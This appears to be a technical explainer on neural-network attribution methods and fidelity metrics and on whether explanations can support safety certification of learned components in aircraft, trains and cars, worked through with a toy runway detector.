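# Evaluating Attribution and Explainability Methods for Industrial Certification

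## What certification demands and why explanations were sought

Attribution and explainability methods are techniques for showing how a trained neural network arrived at an output. An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by its importance to one output. A heatmap displays these scores over the image. A concept-based explanation instead uses features the network has learned, such as "stripes". Certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows an authority, with documents and test results, that a product meets the applicable requirements.

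Explainability became relevant to certification when makers of aircraft, trains and cars began to plan for components that learn their behaviour from data, such as a detector that finds a runway in a camera image. Certification practice had developed around software that engineers write by hand and can account for line by line. Nobody can account for a trained network in that way, and explanations looked like a possible substitute. Whether they can serve as a substitute depends largely on how anyone would know that an explanation is correct.

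### How an airborne component gets certified

The authority for aircraft is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, summarises the basic rule for onboard systems: the system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The authorities leave the method of proof to industry standards, which they recognise as acceptable means of compliance. For software, the standard is DO-178C, published in 2011, and its European equivalent is ED-12C.

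Certification starts with the aircraft's functions and comes to code much later. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, divide those functions among systems and subsystems, and work out what would happen if each one failed. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative table for an automated landing. An erroneous pitch angle counts as catastrophic, so the design may allow it at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect the runway counts only as major, with a limit of one in ten thousand; in this design, conventional subsystems bound and monitor the detector's output, and the detector never moves the controls itself.

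Severity then determines the software's level, from A for catastrophic failures down to E for failures with no effect on safety, and the level determines how much the applicant has to show. In the NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 63 at C and 26 at D. Level E has none. A typical objective is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. In EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the guidance consists of such objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the applicant has satisfied them. Under the FAA's advisory circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

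All this depends on traceability. According to Durand and colleagues, each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. The trace also runs backwards, so code that serves no requirement does not belong in the aircraft.

DO-178C contains very little about why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument in *Explicate '78*, a study for the FAA. At level D, the argument is that the software's high-level requirements satisfactorily refine what the wider system needs from it, and that the executable code satisfies those requirements. Both steps are necessary because a program can meet its written requirements and still fail at its job if the requirements were wrong. The stricter levels add low-level requirements and a software architecture between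 the high-level requirements and the code. Holloway had to infer the underlying assumption that, if a separate safety process has put the right requirements on the software, justified confidence that the software is correct is enough for confidence that it will not contribute to unsafe conditions. The safety argument therefore depends on being able to write down the requirements and check the code against them.

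### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A runway detector fails on both counts. Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can describe, in text or in a formal model, every way a runway may look across different weather, light and sensor quirks. Engineers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, and use training to find a function that fits. Because the images partly replace the requirements, the applicant faces the difficult task of describing the conditions in which the detector will operate (its operational design domain) and showing that the images represent them properly.

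The break in traceability is sharper on the code side. The program that runs a network is mostly a routine for multiplying and adding, which an engineer can trace as usual. But whatever the network has learned about runways is in its parameters, and Durand and colleagues give three reasons why these cannot be traced. First, there are often millions of parameters, and different subsets become active for different inputs, so it is impossible to follow the effect of any single one on the output. Second, the parameters come from example data rather than from physics or a requirement, so an engineer would have to trace the data first. Third, the intermediate layers of some networks build representations that become more powerful and less interpretable with depth.

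Losing the trace also removes the protection against extraneous behaviour. A mislabelled or biased dataset, or an ill-chosen training procedure, can introduce behaviour into the network that nobody asked for, and Vidot and colleagues see no way for the usual activities to measure or prevent it. They also observe that classical software never needed explainability as a separate property, because requirements and traceability together let an engineer interpret each line. They suggest that when engineers can no longer do this, explanations might restore some of the confidence where the safety level calls for it.

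### DEEL and its 2021 white paper

Much of the work on this idea comes from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project that joins IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI in Toulouse with IVADO and CRIAQ in Montreal. In 2021 it described itself as a team of 60 that combined academic researchers and industrial engineers. It produced Xplique, a toolkit for computing and scoring explanations. Its certification workgroup drew on Airbus, Safran, Thales and others for aeronautics, on the French railway operator SNCF, and on Renault and Continental for cars.

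In March 2021 the workgroup published the second version of its white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses "certification" loosely because the three industries have different approval processes. A railway system needs an independent safety assessment before approval. Car equipment has no certification of its own, but a new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms. Manufacturers adopt standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily. The workgroup considered only neural networks and other models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed once in service. It identified seven main challenges, including robustness, data quality and explainability.

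Certification had dealt with opaque components before. The workgroup notes that complex off-the-shelf processors already fly, although their designs are only partly open to their users. Authorities accept these processors because they are mature, with long service, wide use and a falling rate of newly found faults. A network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such record. Some learned models are also transparent. Unlike a neural network, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests, so the path from root to leaf explains the answer, and the whole tree can serve as a complete set of low-level requirements.

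#### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Delseny and colleagues tie explanation to understanding, which they treat as the ability to reason about a system's behaviour without running experiments on it. Two properties of an explanation, interpretability and completeness, are in tension. *Interpretability* means that a person can connect the representation to something already in their mental model. A series of pictures of a falling ball is interpretable because everyone knows how things fall. *Completeness* means that the description suffices for a given goal. It includes precision, meaning enough detail to draw the right inference, and scope, meaning the conditions in which the explanation holds. Predicting where a ball will land, for example, does not require general relativity. An explanation that is complete for one person may be useless to another with a different goal.

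The white paper distinguishes three audiences. Regular users need highly interpretable information with few details about the processing. Developers, both data scientists and domain experts, need precise information about how outputs depend on inputs, and completeness matters most to them. External entities such as certification authorities have to judge whether the model has the required properties. An authority can also ask the applicant to demonstrate that regular users get adequate explanations.

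For the safety side of certification the workgroup then takes three cases, according to how much the system does alone.

When a system is fully autonomous, no human reads explanations while it runs. Explanations matter after a failure, when investigators look for the root cause and a way to fix it. They would also have to establish how far the fault extends, which is hard because the training algorithm, not a designer, determined its boundaries.

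In the second case, the system can hand control to an operator, for instance when it receives an input far from its training data. The operator must understand, in very little time, the situation, why the system handed over control, what problem it could not solve, and which actions are still possible. The operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic, and studying it might do harm by slowing their reaction.

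Under supervised autonomy, the operator watches the system and overrides it when they disagree. A doctor reviewing a machine's diagnosis has time, and needs to know why the model ranked it above the alternatives. A driver with hands on the wheel has almost no time, and needs to see at once what the vehicle has decided and which element of the surroundings is responsible, perhaps as an overlay on the view of the road. The driver's need closely matches what attribution methods are meant to provide, so a heatmap may seem sufficient.

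#### The missing proof of correctness

According to the workgroup, explanations could help certification by helping the end user operate the system and by giving the authority confidence in it. The second use fits naturally into DO-178C. When Holloway sorted the standard's 71 level A objectives, only 21 looked like direct claims or evidence about the correctness of the software. Another 36 supported confidence in that evidence, and 14 set the context. Test coverage belongs with the 36, because a program may be correct even if the tests never exercised some of its statements, but there is less reason to believe that it is. An explanation of a network would presumably also be supporting evidence.

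Any evidence has to be sound, but Delseny and colleagues write in the white paper that concrete methods for showing that an explanation of a model is correct were "still lacking", and that the means of producing accurate explanations were not fully reliable, or not even feasible. They mention two possible solutions, recreating a causal model of the network's behaviour or attaching confidence metrics to explanations. They acknowledge that engineers who had a sufficiently complete causal model might as well fly that model instead of the network.

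The section closes with five open challenges:

- **5.1** How can designers make sure that operators can interpret the information, and connect it with their own knowledge?
- **5.2** What information is necessary and sufficient for the action that the operator must take in the time available?
- **5.3** To what extent does certification need explainability?
- **5.4** When is an explanation acceptable, and what metrics would show how much confidence it deserves?
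- **5.5** How can investigators explain what a learned system did after an incident or accident?

Challenge 5.3 is more contentious than it looks. Elsewhere in the white paper, the workgroup says a model may remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires more. Durand and colleagues go further and call explainability "unnecessary for the certification argument". They argue that network architectures are too numerous and change too fast for anyone to certify each one by its internal workings, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance that could itself improve safety. They would rather estimate the probability of failure over the whole operational domain, using a test set that the developers have never seen. Explanations would still be useful for debugging and accident analysis. EASA, by contrast, includes explainability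 objectives in its machine learning guidance.

Challenge 5.4 logically comes first, regardless of one's view on 5.3, because even an authority that wanted explanations would need grounds for accepting a particular one.

### Local and global, fidelity and plausibility

Two distinctions help clarify what those grounds might be. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as why the detector reported a runway in this frame. A *global* explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as which features it relies on across all its operating conditions. Vidot and colleagues classify SHAP and DeepLIFT, two methods that score input features, as global, but they describe both as giving each feature's contribution to a given prediction, which is local in the sense used here. An investigator asking about one landing needs a local explanation, while an authority deciding whether to approve the detector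 needs a global one. A set of well-chosen heatmaps is not enough for that decision, because the next frame may be different.

The other distinction is between *fidelity*, or faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and *plausibility*, which is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Vidot and colleagues cite a related pair from four principles that Phillips and colleagues had proposed: an explanation should be meaningful to its audience, and it should accurately represent how the algorithm produced the output. "Meaningful" is a little broader than "plausible", since a reader can understand an explanation and still find it implausible.

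Suppose that the runway lies in mown grass in nearly every training image, and the network learns to report a runway when it finds a long gap in a green field. The grass is then a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data without causing it. At an airfield in the desert or under snow, the detector may miss the runway. An engineer shows a pilot a heatmap for one approach, and the bright area covers the runway. The pilot finds the heatmap plausible because that is where pilots look, but it misrepresents how the model detects runways. If the bright area had covered the grass, the pilot would have found the heatmap odd, but it would have been more valuable because it would have exposed the fault before the aircraft flew.

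Black-box testing would reveal this fault without any heatmap if the test set included enough desert and snow, and Durand and colleagues want the test set to span the operational domain, including rare cases. But somebody has to think of listing the ground around the runway as a condition that varies. A faithful explanation could prompt that thought, whereas a merely plausible one would discourage it. The pilot's approval doesn't show which kind of explanation the heatmap is, because the pilot checks it only against his or her own idea of a runway, not against the network. Checking it against the network requires a further test, such as replacing the grass in the image with sand and running the detector again.

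## How attribution methods produce a heatmap

A crude way to measure how much the grass matters is to replace it with sand and run the detector again. Attribution methods make a similar measurement for every part of the image. Given an input x and a model f that returns a number, such as the score for "runway", they compute an importance φᵢ for each part i of x.

White-box methods compute the values from the network's gradients or internal activations. Black-box methods only run the network on altered inputs, so they also work on a component whose supplier keeps the parameters secret. There are many methods of both kinds, with more than 14 in the DEEL toolkit alone (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022, *Xplique*).

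A toy runway detector helps to show how they differ. It sees four patches: runway markings M, edge lines E, grass G and sky S. Each patch is present (1), absent (0), or somewhere in between if it is partly faded. The detector's score is

f = 0.05 + 0.3M + 0.4ME + 0.25G

The full image scores 1.0 and the empty one 0.05. The edge lines help only when the markings are visible too, the grass is a spurious cue, and the sky has no effect. Nobody has such a formula for a real network, but here we can use it to check every method by hand.

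### White-box methods

#### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The simplest white-box method uses this rate as the pixel's importance:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Computing the gradients takes one forward pass through the network to get the score and one backward pass to get its derivatives for all pixels at once. For the toy detector's full image, the gradients are 0.7 for the markings, 0.4 for the edges, 0.25 for the grass and 0 for the sky.

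The gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this is a problem, using a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only input is given no importance. Something similar can happen when a detector's score for a runway has already levelled off. Slightly brighter markings would not change the score, so the markings would not appear in the heatmap.

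Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, with bright specks all over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from one image towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network gave the right label all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They suspected that such meaningless local variation causes the specks, though they allowed that the network might really depend on scattered pixels. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with its own random noise δ:

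φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + δ)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well in their examples, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. In *Xplique*, a set of slides on the toolkit, Fel, Hervier and colleagues suggest about 80 copies for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each map therefore requires 50 to 80 gradients instead of one.

Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye, looking for highlights that stayed on the object. This tests plausibility, and a cleaner map may or may not be more faithful. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. A SmoothGrad map can therefore be accurate for a function that differs slightly from the deployed model.

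#### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat regions differently. In their method, Integrated Gradients, the user picks a baseline x′, often a black image, and fades it gradually into the real image x. The method averages a pixel's gradient over this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the single-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the score. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as *completeness*. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually comes within 5% of the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

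For the toy detector, the baseline is the image with all four patches absent. The gradient for the edges is 0.4M. Because the markings fade in along with the other patches, this gradient grows from 0 to 0.4 along the path and averages 0.2, so the edges get 0.2. The markings get 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the grass 0.25 and the sky 0. The total is 0.95, which equals the difference between the detector's scores for the image and the baseline.

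Sarpong and Commey show that any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives the same total, but different paths may divide it differently. A correct total therefore doesn't mean that the division is right. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also gives zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, however the network uses that pixel. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which never appears in such maps if black has the value zero. Dark tarmac could also disappear from the map with a black baseline.

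#### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the inside of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and weight each one by the average gradient of the score over its Z positions:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

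heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ )

The ReLU in Grad-CAM removes regions that count against the class. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is one of the methods that require the least computation.

The drawback is low resolution. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis from Toulouse, gives the grid size as 14 × 14 in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7 × 7 in the common ResNet50. The software then stretches the grid over the image by interpolation. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 pixels, and a distant runway may fit inside a single cell. The heatmap's smooth outline comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the network.

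The averaging can also remove a pattern from the map. If the pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging to improve faithfulness. Grad-CAM also requires a convolutional network and a choice of layer.

### Black-box methods

#### Occlusion and RISE

*Occlusion* covers one patch at a time with a baseline value and records how far the score falls:

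φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with patch i at its baseline)

Without the markings, the toy detector's score falls to 0.3, so the markings get 0.7. The edges get 0.4, the grass 0.25 and the sky 0. These values match the gradient's because the toy score changes linearly as any one patch fades, which is rarely true of real networks.

A 7 × 7 grid needs only 50 runs of the network. But occlusion removes one patch at a time, so it misses redundancy. Suppose a detector needs just one of two threshold markings. Covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both zero attribution, even though the detector would fail if both were covered.

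RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many patches at once. It draws random masks on a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7, that hide about half of the image, and runs the network on each masked image. The importance of a patch is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

φᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

Here m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. For the toy detector, this gives 0.675 for the markings, 0.55 for the grass, 0.525 for the edges and 0.425 for the sky. The sky's value is the average score over all masks, so only the differences between patches are meaningful. RISE also needs many runs for the averages to settle, about 8,000 for one explanation according to Fel.

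#### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into regions of similar pixels, switches random sets of them off, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. It looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · ( f(x with mask z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ )² + penalty

In this expression, z lists which regions are on, π(z) gives more influence to masked images that are close to the original, and the penalty favours simple models. The fitted weights are the attributions.

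The result depends on π. If every combination of the toy detector's patches counts equally, the best linear fit assigns weights of 0.5 to the markings, 0.2 to the edges, 0.25 to the grass and 0 to the sky. If nearly all the influence goes to images with at most one patch missing, the weights approach those of occlusion, where the edges have 0.4. Changing π can therefore move the edges from below the grass to above it, even though the detector is the same.

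KernelSHAP removes this freedom by choosing π so that the weights equal *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the patches to an empty image one at a time in random order, and crediting each patch with the rise in the score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the patch's average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

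The sum runs over every set S of other patches, and d is the number of patches. In the toy detector, the edges add 0.4 if the markings are already there and nothing otherwise. The markings come before the edges in half of the orders, so the edges get 0.2. The markings get 0.5, the grass 0.25 and the sky 0, as with Integrated Gradients.

The weighting that produces these values, for an image with k patches visible, is

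π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of d. With four patches, an image with one or three visible has a weight of 1/4, and an image with two visible has a weight of 1/8. The full and empty images have infinite weight, which means that the fit must match them exactly, and this guarantees completeness.

An exact calculation needs every combination of patches, which is more than 500 trillion for a 7 × 7 grid. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample, which introduces some error. Many of the combinations are also unlike anything in the training data, such as edge lines surrounded by black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such images could distort the attributions, and the same concern applies to RISE and LIME.

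### Sobol attribution

Engineers who simulate physical systems have long had a similar problem, because their models have many uncertain inputs and each run takes time. They use global sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that cause most of the variation in the output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the DEEL project, applied this analysis to images by treating their patches as the uncertain inputs.

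They lay an 11 × 11 grid over the image and draw masks that assign a number m between 0 and 1 to each of the 121 cells. The masked image is

x · m + (1 − m) · μ

A cell with m = 1 is unchanged, a cell with m = 0 takes the baseline value μ, and a cell with m = 0.5 is halfway between its original value and μ. RISE and LIME only switch cells on or off. The network then scores all the masked images, and Sobol indices divide the variance of the scores.

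The *first-order index* measures what a cell does on its own:

Sᵢ = Var( E[ f | mᵢ ] ) / Var(f)

To obtain it, fix the cell's mask value, average the score over all the other cells, and see how much this average varies as the cell's value changes. The *total index* adds every interaction in which the cell takes part:

Tᵢ = E[ Var( f | all mask values except mᵢ ) ] / Var(f)

The total index measures the variance that remains when cell i varies and the other cells stay fixed, averaged over the settings of those other cells. It is never smaller than the first-order index. A wide gap between the two means that the cell's effect depends on other cells.

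In the toy detector, the gap between the first-order and total indices changes which patch ranks second. If the masks switch each patch on or off with equal chance, the markings alone account for 64% of the variance, the grass for 16%, the edges alone for 10%, and the combination of markings and edges for the remaining 10%. The grass ranks second by the first-order index, but the edges rank second by the total index, which also counts the combination and so gives them 20%.

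The distribution of the mask values also affects the result. When the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the Toulouse method, the combination's share drops below 4%, and the grass stays ahead even on the total index, by 17% to 15%. Fel and colleagues found a related effect when they applied the method to a language model that classified film reviews. Their masks removed about half of the words, and the method did worse than occlusion, which removes only one word. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the method did about as well as occlusion.

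#### Estimating the indices

To estimate the total indices, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of N masks, A and B. For each cell i they then make a third set, Cⁱ, which is a copy of A except that the values for cell i come from B. The estimate is

Tᵢ ≈ Σⱼ ( f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⁱⱼ) )² / ( 2N · Var(f) )

The two images in each pair in this sum differ in only one cell, so the method resembles occlusion repeated from many partly faded starting images. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws do, so fewer are needed.

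The two original sets and the d modified ones require N(d + 2) runs. With N = 32 and d = 121, that is 3,936 runs, about half of the 8,000 that RISE uses. On the same graphics processor, one explanation of a ResNet50 took 6.4 seconds with Sobol attribution and 13.2 with RISE. Using fewer runs than RISE did not reduce fidelity as measured by the deletion score, which tracks how fast the model's score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. On ResNet50V2, Sobol attribution scored 0.121 and RISE 0.127, where lower is better. Sobol attribution still scored 0.123 with 1,968 runs, but its score worsened to 0.151 with 492.

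Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the ranking of patches settles. After 1,000 runs, the rank correlation with the same method's 10,000-run explanation was 0.8 for Sobol attribution and 0.65 for RISE. Because they compared each method with itself, this is evidence of stability, not of correctness.

Variance has no sign, so a patch that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant, which takes the sign from occlusion. They recommend it for images with several kinds of object and the unsigned version for images with only one kind.

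### HSIC attribution

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reduces the number of runs further. If a patch doesn't matter, its visibility is statistically independent of the score, so knowing whether the patch was visible doesn't help predict the score. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures how far two quantities are from independence, and with suitable settings it is zero only if they are independent.

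The method runs the network on p masked images, with each patch of a 7 × 7 grid either visible or black, and computes for each patch

HSICᵢ ≈ tr( K H L H ) / (p − 1)²

K is a p × p table that records, for every pair of masked images, whether the patch was in the same state in both. L records how similar the two images' scores were. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large when pairs with the patch in the same state also tend to have similar scores.

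For on/off masks, HSIC amounts to comparing the whole distribution of scores when the patch is visible with the distribution when it is hidden, so it can detect a patch that makes the score vary more without changing its average.

The savings arise because every patch uses the same p runs. Sobol attribution needs an extra block of runs for each patch, so for a comparable estimation error it takes p(d + 2) runs where HSIC takes p. Novello and colleagues used 764 runs for a fast version and 1,536 for a more accurate one. Their average times for explaining a ResNet50 prediction were:

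| Method | Access | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | white-box | 0.06 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | white-box | 0.13 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | black-box | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 1.02 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | black-box | 1.67 |
| KernelSHAP | black-box | 4.10 |
| Sobol | black-box | 5.25 |
| LIME | black-box | 6.48 |
| RISE | black-box | 8.43 |

The fast version was more than eight times as fast as RISE and slightly faster than Integrated Gradients. Small differences in these timings mean little, because the times must depend partly on the implementation. In the same comparison, a plain gradient map took 0.36 seconds, longer than SmoothGrad, which has to average many gradients. On fidelity, HSIC had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods, but RISE did better on insertion, which adds pixels to a blank image instead of removing them.

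#### Object detectors and pairs of patches

A runway detector usually returns a box and an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object, as well as a class score. To explain such a model, Novello and colleagues used an existing method that combines three measures into one number: how well the new box overlaps the original, how similar the class probabilities are, and how confident the detector is that an object is present. They tested HSIC on YOLOv4, a common detector, where it took 34 seconds per image, against 155 for D-RISE (the version of RISE for detectors) and 192 for KernelSHAP. That is fast enough for an investigator but too slow for a pilot on final approach. In one image where YOLOv4 had labelled a zebra as a cat, the heatmap highlighted a real cat in the corner, a possible clue to the error.

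HSIC can also score pairs of patches, which an ordinary heatmap can't show. The interaction of patches i and j is the HSIC of the two together minus the HSIC of each alone. This subtraction is valid only with a particular choice of K, and Novello and colleagues prove that a simple one works when each patch is visible with probability one half. In a picture of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, while the best single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They picked their example images by hand because many images show no strong interaction. A high pair score doesn't prove that the model multiplies two cues, the way the toy detector multiplies M and E, because two patches whose effects simply add up can jointly shape the distribution of scores and get a positive value too.

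### Two correct answers about the same detector

For the toy detector, the results so far are:

| Method | Markings | Edges | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Sobol total index, on/off masks | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Sobol total index, gradual masks | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |

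Occlusion ranks the edges above the grass, while Shapley values rank them below it. Neither result contains an error; they differ because the detector adds the term 0.4ME only when markings and edges are both present. Removing either one loses the whole 0.4, so occlusion attributes the full 0.4 to each. Its values add up to 1.35, more than the 0.95 difference in the detector's output between the full image and the empty one. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have to add up to 0.95, so they split the 0.4 equally between markings and edges.

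Occlusion measures how far the score would fall if one patch were removed and the rest of the image stayed the same. This is the right measure for predicting what would happen if snow covered the edge lines: the score would drop by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the rise in score from the empty image to the full one among the patches. These shares are better for measuring how much of the score depends on a spurious cue, such as the grass, which here accounts for 0.25 of the 0.95 rise, or about a quarter. Using the shares to predict the effect of snow on the edge lines would underestimate the loss by half.

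Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the first input, because that input limits the score. Shapley values attribute half to each input. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

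### What the baseline changes

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking without any change to the method. Suppose the toy baseline already contains the markings and lacks only the other patches. Its score is 0.35, which leaves 0.65 to share out. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients then give 0 to the markings, 0.4 to the edges and 0.25 to the grass. The edges now rank above the grass because the methods measure what each patch adds when the markings are already present. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the simpler model f = x₁x₂, and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

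A pixel in a real image always has some value, so "absent" has to mean a particular colour or texture. Even methods that seem to avoid this choice may still involve it. For example, the usual masks in Sobol attribution fade each cell towards the value μ, although the Xplique slides by Fel and colleagues list the method as having no baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. For object recognition they recommend a black image. Noise would also qualify, but they found that black may give cleaner pictures. However, black is not always neutral. If a detector was trained partly on night approaches, a black patch could represent unlit ground. In a daylight scene, a black square may lower the score because the training data contained nothing like it, rather than because the hidden patch mattered.

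A blurred copy of the image looks more natural but can hide the spurious cues an engineer is looking for. Blurred grass is still green, so if the detector responds to the green colour, blurring the grass leaves the score unchanged. The grass then gets an importance of zero, and the cue does not appear in the heatmap.

Averaging over many real images as baselines removes the dependence on any single one, but it takes more runs. A generative model can fill in the removed part of the image with realistic content, but it may add its own mistakes. Since no choice is neutral, Sarpong and Commey want anyone who reports an attribution to state the baseline used.

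A baseline can also replace the grass with sand. For an aircraft, sand is probably more useful than black, because the aircraft may one day approach a desert airfield and because the result has a definite meaning, namely how much of the score depends on the ground being grass rather than sand. Comparing grass with snow would require a separate run.

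## How fidelity metrics score a heatmap

The toy detector has a formula, so anyone can check its heatmaps by hand. Real networks have no comparable ground truth. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that if researchers already knew what mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to create a ground truth by generating images from known rules, but they had to use very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. Even a formula can allow more than one correct heatmap, since occlusion and Shapley values give different but correct heatmaps for the toy detector.

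Comparing heatmaps with outlines drawn by people measures plausibility rather than fidelity. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko make this objection in *RISE* (2018), which introduced the method of that name.

Fidelity metrics treat a heatmap as a set of predictions about the model. If a patch has a high value, changing that patch should change the output a lot. The metrics differ in which patches they change, how many they change at once, and how they compare the result with the heatmap.

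### Deletion and insertion

The *deletion* metric replaces the pixels of an image with a baseline value, starting with those that the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *Insertion* starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues are usually credited with both metrics, although Fel notes that others had proposed similar ones earlier under different names.

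With d equal steps and scores f₀, f₁, …, f_d, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

area = (1/d) · [ (f₀ + f_d)/2 + f₁ + … + f_{d−1} ]

For the toy detector, occlusion ranks the patches as markings, edges, grass, sky. Shapley values rank them as markings, grass, edges, sky. The scores after each step are:

| Patches changed | Deletion, occlusion | Deletion, Shapley | Insertion, occlusion | Insertion, Shapley |
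|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.656 | 0.619 |

The deletion score is (0.525 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05)/4 = 0.294 for the occlusion ranking and (0.525 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.231 for the Shapley ranking. Lower is better for deletion, so the Shapley ranking scores better. The insertion score is (0.525 + 0.35 + 0.75 + 1.00)/4 = 0.656 for occlusion and (0.525 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 1.00)/4 = 0.619 for Shapley. Higher is better for insertion, so occlusion scores better on this metric.

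The cause is again the term that needs both markings and edges. Once the markings have been removed, the edges add nothing to the score, so removing the grass is the quickest way to lower it further. When the markings are present, the edges add 0.4 and the grass only 0.25. The Shapley ranking gets the best possible deletion score and the occlusion ranking gets the best possible insertion score, but no single heatmap can get both. Both rankings beat a random ranking, which averages 0.442 on either metric.

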